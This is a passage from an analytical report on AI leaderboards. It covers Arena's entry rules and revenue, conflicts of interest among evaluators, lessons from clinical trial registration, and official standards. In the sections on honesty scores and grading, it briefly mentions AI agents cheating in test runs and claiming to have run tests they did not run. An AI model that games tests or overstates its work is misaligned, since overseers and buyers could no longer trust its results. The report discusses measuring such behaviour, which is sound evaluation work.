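Most of this evidence shows that a problem exists but doesn't show that the remedy works. Nobody seems to have applied a new rule to some developers and compared them with the rest. Two other remedies, tuning every model before the test and making developers rank their own models in advance, have worked in small experiments or simulations but not yet on a major leaderboard.

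### Rules on which models may enter

Limiting how many private variants a developer can test reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it. If identical variants' scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, allowing three variants instead of 27 cuts the expected gain from picking the highest scorer from about 20 points to about 8. If the operator counted only votes cast after release, the gain would average zero, however many variants the developer had tested. Arena instead keeps the earlier votes and labels the score preliminary until enough new ones arrive. Discarding the earlier votes would leave a new model without a score for its first 1,000 votes or more, probably in the week when the developer and the press most want one.

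Readers can't tell from fresh votes that a developer chose a variant to suit voters' taste, but publishing the other variants' scores would at least let them see how much selection took place. To protect unreleased products, the operator could wait until launch and publish only the number of variants the developer tested and the range of their scores.

Developers could avoid both rules by testing elsewhere. Design Arena, a rival voting site, sells them private evaluations and data on users' preferences, according to the research firm Sacra. Developers can also train a reward model on published Arena votes, as Wen and colleagues did, and use it to compare thousands of variants without any operator knowing. Entry rules can make published scores fairer but can't stop developers from building models to win votes.

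The rule that the ranked model must be the released one is easier to enforce. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its public release must now announce publicly that the release will follow within two weeks of the score, and must give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the listed model until it can test the released one. Once a public model enters testing, Arena will not pause or stop the process, and it publishes the score whatever it is.

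However, developers may choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, for Arena, and Arena's policy does not require it to match the one in their product. The same model can be chatty under one system prompt and terse under another. Operators could check for this by buying access anonymously and comparing the answers. The founders of Artificial Analysis have said that they test models this way.

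### Hidden questions, repeated trials and separate scores

Keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that models train on them, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the EU. But a developer that runs its own model receives every question the first time a leaderboard operator tests that model, and its staff could then write the answers themselves. A contract can forbid this, though outsiders would struggle to detect a breach.

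Keeping questions secret also makes bad ones harder to find. OpenAI had to read SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to discover that about 30% of them were broken. An operator can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by replacing questions on a schedule and publishing the old ones. If it replaced a quarter of them every three months, each question would stay in use for a year before outsiders could inspect it. Three-quarters of the questions would carry over from one edition to the next, which would let the operator adjust for changes in difficulty.

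With a limited number of runs, a leaderboard operator has to choose between measuring reliability and measuring average ability. If the operator uses 500 runs to ask 500 questions once each, the average score of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Asking 100 questions five times each could raise the standard error to as much as 4 points, because repeating a question provides little information about the questions left out. But the operator has to repeat questions to find out whether the model is right every time. A sensible compromise is to ask most questions once and repeat a random sample of them.

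Separate scores for accuracy, honesty and reliability would tell buyers more than a single rank, but journalists and developers would probably still look for one winner. An operator could instead keep one ranking and set a minimum standard for honesty, such as excluding any model that cheats in more than 5% of runs. That rule would have removed Gemini 4 Neon, the leader on LiveBench, but not GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, according to Gray Swan's December figures. It would give developers a strong reason to improve a model that cheated in 6% of runs, but almost no reason to improve one already at 4%.

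Operators' choice of grading method can also narrow what they test. The International Network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, and recommends checking a representative sample of the grades against human judgments. This matters for honesty because a program can check a multiple-choice answer more easily than it can establish whether an agent really ran the tests it claims to have run.

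A retirement date helps when a test has leaked or the leading models already score close to the maximum. Announcing the date in advance also avoids suspicion about motives. OpenAI invited that suspicion when it dropped SWE-bench Verified while a competitor held the record.

### How Arena became a $100 million business

Some of these remedies would restrict services that operators sell, so the operators' sources of income matter. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Contrary Research dates the company's formal launch to April 2025. At the time, LMArena wrote that it had not fully worked out a business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. It raised $100 million in May and introduced a paid service, AI Evaluations, in September.

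Arena's annualised revenue, which projects its current pace of sales over a whole year, passed $30 million by December 2025. By June 2026 it had reached $100 million, or about $8 million a month. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so the income does not recur automatically. A large customer could therefore cut its spending quickly if it became unhappy with Arena.

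Investors have put $450 million into LMArena over three rounds. Felicis and the University of California's investment office led the $150 million round in January 2026, joined by Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed and others, according to LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round in October that valued the company at $3.1 billion. The investment arms of Salesforce and Dell also took part in that round.

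Arena's customers include companies that it ranks. In its description of *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a podcast interview with Arena's founders, TechCrunch asks whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. TechCrunch also calls the ranked companies "backers", but none of these three is among the investors that Arena has named, so their money presumably pays for evaluations. Arena does share investors with two of them. Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI. Their influence may be limited because they have interests in different developers, but a small developer that shares no investors with Arena has none to favour it.

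There is no public evidence that Arena has changed a score to please a customer. Blind voting would make this difficult, and developers would complain if a competitor's score rose without explanation. Money is more likely to influence policies, such as how many private variants a developer may test or which scores stay secret. Arena earns its revenue by giving developers feedback on their models, and a strict limit on private testing would restrict a very similar service.

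Paying could also help a developer even without favouritism. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that customers of AI Evaluations can obtain samples of the underlying feedback to verify their results. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena's data greatly raised a model's win rate on similar prompts. If the samples are large enough for training, a paying developer can prepare for Arena's voters better than one that can't afford the service.

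Arena's safeguards are mostly promises and partial openness. In 2025 LMArena pledged to remain "neutral, open, community-driven", and it says it treats all models the same. It publishes the code that calculates the rankings and logs changes to its method. Arena also says anyone can audit the leaderboard with the data it has released, but that data includes only a fraction of the votes. Outsiders can use it to check the method but not to recalculate the full ranking. Arena's entry rules don't require it to disclose which ranked developers are customers or how much they pay.

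Disclosure would take little effort. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) proposes that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and separate the staff who serve clients from those who evaluate models, as financial firms do. Arena could add two columns to its leaderboard, one marking paying customers and one giving the number of private variants each developer had tested. Readers could then check whether either is associated with a higher rank.

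### Other operators and their conflicts

A leaderboard operator that sells training data can favour its customers without meaning to. Scale AI, for example, has ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while listing both as customers. Bansal and Maini simulated this problem using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for two companies' experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each model's answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged both copies on 805 new requests.

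GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, and Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time. On a scale like Arena's, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude judged. Language models tend to favour their own writing, so human experts might be less biased. But the simulation shows how a conflict can arise even if a company keeps its test questions secret from its customers and everyone judges honestly.

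Artificial Analysis relies on partners for expertise and test material. In September 2026 it launched a Cyber Index, which measures how well agents find and fix security flaws in software. Collinear AI and Vercel each contributed a test that stays private, and IBM and NVIDIA advised on scope and methods (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The third test came from researchers at Berkeley. IBM and NVIDIA also develop AI models, so their own models could compete in the ranking they advised on.

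This arrangement has advantages, since security companies know which flaws matter and private tests are harder to train on. Artificial Analysis also names its partners and states what each contributed, which is more than Epoch AI first did with FrontierMath. It could also publish, for each partner, a version of the ranking that leaves out that partner's test. If the partner's own model or a close customer's fell sharply in that version, readers would know to treat that model's rank with caution.

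Non-profit evaluators avoid some of these problems, but they still need money and access to models. METR says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. It still depends on their cooperation, because a company can refuse to let it test an unreleased model. Non-profit status also doesn't by itself prevent conflicts of interest, as the FrontierMath case showed.

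Governments can pay for tests without selling anything to developers. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests AI models on data their developers have never seen. Developers and owners of suitable data take part voluntarily, and NIST publishes the results. The programme resembles a public leaderboard with hidden questions and no paying customers. NIST's *FAQs* list only three initial subjects: quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST plans to add language processing later. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to others and that a good score is not an endorsement.

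Other government testing is less useful to the public. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the measures, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Secret results might influence what a developer releases, but they can't guide buyers or improve a developer's reputation.

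Governments may also take on conflicts of interest through their partners. In October, Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with NIST's AI centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Agencies that use DualChem to compare Meta's models with others should know about that stake, however good the test may be.

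### What happened when medicine required registration

Medicine has tried a remedy for selective publication that closely resembles publishing every variant. Researchers who measured many outcomes in a drug trial could once report whichever looked best. Since 2000 they have been able to register a trial in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, and name its main outcome before they see the results. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005.

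In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, but all the later ones had.

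Registration may not explain the whole difference. Ordinary care for heart disease also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. Without registration, the researchers might have presented some of those benefits as the main result.

Registration worked less well when nobody enforced it. For *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found that 58 had left out outcomes specified in advance or added others without saying so. US law requires many trials to post their results within a year of completion. In 2020, when the regulator had not fined anyone, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre found that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 64% had reported at all.

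For leaderboards, the equivalent would be for a developer to name the version it intends to release, and the benchmarks it will report, before it sees any scores. It could still release a different version, but readers would know it had changed its plan. Enforcement should be easier than in medicine because an operator such as Arena runs the tests and already has developers' private scores.

The comparison with drug trials has limits. A drug trial tests whether one treatment works, so choosing the best outcome afterwards is misleading. A developer with ten variants is also trying to find the best one, and users may benefit if it succeeds. Registration would expose lucky scores and omitted benchmarks, but it would not make voters better at detecting false statements.

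### Official and professional standards

No standard described here binds the operators of public leaderboards. The binding rules apply to developers, and the guidance for evaluators is voluntary.

| Standard | Binding? | Whom it addresses | Does it cover public rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers of general-purpose models | No |
| EU code of practice | Only for developers that sign | The same developers | No |
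| NIST AI 800-2 | No | Anyone who runs automated benchmarks | The tests behind them, not who may enter |
| International Network's guidance | No | Outside evaluators | The same |
| AEF-1 | No | Outside evaluators and developers | No |
| BetterBench | No | Benchmark builders | The tests behind them |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, offers one way to show compliance, though Meta refused to sign it. As the International Network notes, the code requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the test measures what it is meant to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). Many public benchmarks would not easily meet all three requirements. But the code applies them to a developer's own assessment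 of dangers such as help with biological weapons, so a developer can comply fully and still advertise a flattering leaderboard rank.

Ordinary consumer law in the EU and the United States prohibits companies from misleading customers in advertising. That could cover a developer that promotes one model with another model's score, but it is much less likely to cover a true score that the developer selected from 27 scores.

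In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on choosing and running automated benchmark tests and on analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes these practices as preliminary and voluntary. A companion document, AI 800-3, proposes better statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in scores, and NIST demonstrates them on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. If leaderboard operators adopted such methods, they would report more ties and fewer new leaders.

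The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the International Network's guidance in July. The guidance builds on NIST's draft. Under it, evaluators should define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and check whether the leading models have already mastered that test. However, the guidance leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. These omissions include much of what matters for honesty, such as whether an agent cheats or overstates its work. A leaderboard operator could therefore follow the guidance perfectly and produce an excellent ranking that measures only ability.

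Governments have started to fill some of these gaps. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers behind the university's work on agent reliability, had already urged NIST to take account of their findings.

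Evaluators have also written standards for themselves. In late 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that includes METR, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access to the model and freedom to publish. These conditions address the conflicts that arise when a developer invites someone to test its model, but they do not cover how leaderboard operators should rank competing companies.

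BetterBench is a checklist of 46 criteria for assessing benchmarks, covering each stage from design to retirement. Anka Reuel, Amelia Hardy and colleagues (2024) applied it to 24 benchmarks and found that quality varied widely and that most did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant. A checklist like this can expose careless work, but it can't establish that a carefully built benchmark measures something users need.

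### The case against regulating leaderboards

Competition between operators may correct some faults without new laws. In September 2025 Scale launched SEAL Showdown, a voting leaderboard that ranks models separately for different regions, professions and age groups, as Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports. Separate rankings can reveal a large minority's preferences that a single average might hide. Readers could also switch to another leaderboard if one operator became obviously biased.

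Readers do not pay for most leaderboards, so operators compete mainly for developers' money. Sacra estimates that Design Arena reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mostly from contracts with leading AI developers. An operator that limits private testing may lose those contracts to one that doesn't. Competition can therefore give readers more rankings while weakening the rules on how developers enter models.

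Buyers can also run their own tests, as several of the product staff interviewed by Hardy and colleagues did. A company's own tasks match its needs, and developers can't train on questions they have never seen. About 30 tasks should roughly distinguish a model that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 70%, but distinguishing 85% from 80% takes about 440 tasks for each model, more than most small firms could prepare and check. Private tests also do little to change what developers work on unless many buyers test for the same quality and tell developers why they chose a competitor.

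The strongest reason for caution is that a law could make a bad measure permanent. If a regulator had required developers to report SWE-Bench Pro scores while OpenAI was recommending the benchmark, developers might still be training for a faulty test. Arena replaced two faulty reliability scores within two weeks, while NIST allowed 60 days just for comments on its benchmark guidance. A legal minimum score would also give developers a stronger reason to game the test than any leaderboard does.

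This argument applies to laws that prescribe a test or a score, and much less to laws that require disclosure. A regulator could require leaderboard operators to state how many variants each developer tested, whether the ranked model is the one on sale, and which ranked companies pay them. Those facts remain useful when the benchmarks change. A university group might find this reporting a burden, so the rule could apply only to operators above a certain revenue, which would include Arena. The rule would also need a regulator willing to impose fines, since most of the clinical trials that DeVito and colleagues studied missed their legal deadline for reporting results when nobody was penalised.
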